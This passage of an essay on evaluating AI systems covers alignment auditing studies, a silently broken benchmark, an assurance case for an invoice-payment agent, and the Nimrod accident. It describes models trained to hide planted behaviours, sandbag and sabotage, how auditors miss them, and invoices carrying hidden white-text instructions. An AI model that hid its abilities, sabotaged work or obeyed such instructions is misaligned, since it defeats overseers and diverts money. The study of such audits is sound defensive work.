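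People can take part in such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents as auditors. One agent that Anthropic built uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. *AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it had the most useful extra tool, which got the model to continue many varied pieces of text. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would have to decide which to act on.

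The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Auditors who practised only on the easier models could greatly overestimate their ability.

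Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that distort the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The training had also made the models' written reasoning much less natural. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models by a gentler method, one auditing tool, which reads a model's half-formed predictions from its inner layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A clumsily planted flaw can therefore make a good auditing method look bad, and if the training leaves an obvious trace inside the model, it can also make a poor method look good.

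The company with the payment agent should therefore plant subtle flaws as well as crude ones. A copy that obeys instructions only when the invoice appears to come from a regular supplier is harder to catch than one that obeys every instruction, and probably more realistic. Old versions of the system prompt that failed in earlier tests would also be a good source of flawed copies.

Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed harmless decoys with models trained to hide their abilities. A team of auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they were allowed to retrain the models.

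An easier test had a better result. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and included two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

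On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged about 2,100 conversations. The human researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that tests its payment agent on thousands of invoices should also have someone read the test records with the worst scores.

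### Tests that fail silently

A test can also break without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for checking AI safety benchmarks. The software was supposed to change the format of each question and measure whether a model's answers changed too. For one type of change, it wrote the new format to a place that the scoring program never read, so on two benchmarks every "changed" question was identical to the original. Someone who saw only the results might have concluded that the models handled such changes well.

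Something similar could easily happen with the payment agent. If the program that converts invoices to plain text deletes white lettering, the agent will never receive the hidden instructions in the test invoices, and it will pass. Testing a copy of the agent that obeys every instruction would reveal the problem, because the copy would pass too. The company would then have to check whether the program also deletes white lettering in live use. If it does, the conversion protects the agent there as well.

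Li and colleagues point out that planting faults requires knowing which ones to plant. They found theirs by closely inspecting their own work, and had introduced one while fixing another. Their study covers only two small models and one set of software, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

### An assurance case for the payment agent

Seeded faults show how well a test works, but somebody still has to explain why passing the tests makes the agent safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out that explanation as a tree, with a main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. A short one for the payment agent might look like this, with invented results:

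- Main claim: A fraudulent email can't make the agent send money to a thief's account.
  - Argument: The banking software pays only accounts in the supplier file, and only staff can add accounts to that file. The agent therefore can't pay a new account even if it obeys the thief.
    - Claim: The banking software refuses all other accounts.
      - Evidence: A tester used the agent's login to order 50 payments to accounts outside the file, and the software refused them all.
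      - Assumption: The live software has the same settings as the test copy.
    - Claim: The agent can't edit the supplier file.
      - Evidence: The live permissions give the agent read-only access, and 20 attempts to edit the file failed.
      - Assumption: Nobody gives the agent a second login.
    - Claim: Staff confirm every new account by calling a number already on file.
      - Evidence: In a drill, staff caught 9 of 10 forged requests.
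      - Assumption: The number on file belongs to the supplier.
- Not tested: thieves who already have an account in the file, dishonest employees, and thieves who control a supplier's phone as well as its mailbox.

The evidence doesn't support the main claim, because staff let one forged request through. The company has to improve the procedure or make a weaker claim. On a checklist, "Do staff confirm new bank details?" would probably have got a "yes".

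The tree also shows how much depends on each assumption. If an engineer gives the agent a second login that can edit the supplier file, the argument fails, no matter how well the agent resists hostile emails.

### The Nimrod safety case

A document written for one specific system can still be worthless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had its own safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005.

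Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He concluded that leaked fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case was the best chance to catch this danger, but its writers missed it. Haddon-Cave found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, left many hazards unresolved, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser then signed off the safety case without checking it properly.

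A long record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A fleet with a 1% chance of a fatal fire each year has a 74% chance of going 30 years without one (0.99³⁰). The Nimrod safety case needed to identify places where fuel could meet a hot surface, which the aircraft's accident record couldn't show.

The accident shows that people can fill in a tailored document as mechanically as a questionnaire, though one accident can't show how often safety cases fail or whether a generic checklist would have done better. A vendor could produce 60 pages about the payment agent, with diagrams of every component, and mark hidden instructions as "further work". Haddon-Cave wanted shorter cases that focus on the main risks and draw on what the people who operate the system know.

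### What tailoring costs

Tailoring takes time even when people do it well. Kim and colleagues tried out their assurance materials by interviewing four people about one system and seven about another, for one to two hours each. Whether such work is worthwhile depends on how much loss it could prevent. Suppose a tailored evaluation costs $15,000. If it halved the payment agent's expected loss of $50,000 a year from injected instructions, it would pay for itself within a year. For an internal search tool with an expected loss of $3,000 a year, the same reduction could take a decade to cover the cost.

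The work also requires skilled people, who are scarce and may disagree. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues consulted thought assessors could make mistakes because they lacked certain skills, judged inconsistently, or were unsure what information they needed. One warned that the consequences could be "quite severe" for a risky system.

Buyers also cannot compare vendors. If one vendor's agent safely handles 99% of the vendor's own test invoices and another's handles 90%, the second agent may still be better, because its vendor may have written harder tests.

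The most serious drawback is that a vendor can abuse its freedom to choose. It could leave hostile emails out of its threat model, arguing that a mail filter handles them, and never test the filter. Some companies may also refuse outside scrutiny. One of the experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, partly because internal teams know the business and the system better.

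### A common baseline and a specific part

One compromise is to divide the evaluation into two parts. The first would be a baseline that every vendor must meet, covering hazards that most systems share. Each vendor would write the second part for its own system, and someone independent would review it.

| | Common baseline | Specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A standards body | The vendor, with additions from the reviewer |
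| Contents for the payment agent | Secure logins, security updates, activity logs, new tests after a model change | Threat model, hostile invoices, payment limits, calls about new bank details |
| What a buyer learns | How the vendor compares with others | Whether the agent's worst failures have tests |
| Main weakness | It omits unusual hazards | The vendor may omit inconvenient ones |

The baseline might be enough for low-risk systems, such as a search tool that covers only public documents. The few available experts could then work on systems that can do serious harm.

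One method for auditing the baseline is the criterion audit, proposed by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published set of requirements, each clear enough for the auditor to reach a definite answer from the available evidence. Auditors need standard training, and at least part of the result becomes public.

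The auditor can test the system directly or examine evidence from tests that the company ran. Lam and colleagues use the second method, which is more efficient for companies with their own internal auditors. An auditor who runs the tests may also find it hard to judge them impartially. But Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Company records may be enough for a baseline item such as security updates. For hostile invoices, the auditor should run at least some of the tests, since the company may have tried only the obvious attacks.

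The researchers work with BABL AI, a company that has used the framework for audits under New York's hiring law. This suggests that auditors can apply the framework, but it doesn't show that they would catch a discriminatory tool. An auditor who follows it perfectly would still compare scores with the median, because the law requires it. The quality of a criterion audit therefore depends on its criteria. For the payment agent, one criterion might require the company to show that its tests catch at least nine of ten seeded faults.

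In the assurance prototype by Kim and colleagues, assessors use a fixed rubric but adapt their questions to the system and the person they are interviewing. They rate both the team's process and its results at every stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch. They can also give an overall grade of "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is more honest than a pass based on whatever the vendor chose to show.

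In the early trials, the assessors learned that managers had pushed for the document-tagging tool so they could show they were doing something with AI, and that the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An employee who used the housing assistance tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

However, the staff already knew about these problems and only had to be asked. Interviews are much less likely to reveal a problem nobody has noticed, such as an agent obeying white text in an invoice. The rubric is supposed to cover results as well, but the researchers didn't collect any data, model results or documents in the trials, so they couldn't test that half properly. They also didn't plant any faults, so nobody knows how many problems the assessors missed.

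The rubric also gives every category equal weight, so for a system like the payment agent, good marks for planning could offset a failure that might cost $500,000. One expert found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors could reduce these problems by weighting each category according to the harm at stake.

An independent reviewer could make the specific part harder to abuse by writing her own list of hazards before she reads the vendor's. She could also give the vendor's testers several copies of the agent, some with flaws only she knows about, and publish the percentage of those flaws they catch. If reviewers took the flaws from a shared, secret and regularly changing collection, as the card industry's council does with its test sites, buyers could compare vendors again even though each vendor wrote its own tests.

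The reviewer would need protections like those auditors had in the Gujarat experiment, such as a fee that doesn't depend on pleasing the vendor. Someone would also need to check her work, since the Nimrod's adviser was supposed to be independent too. A regulator could occasionally send her an assurance case with a known gap, such as a missing assumption or test results from an older model, to see whether she approves it.
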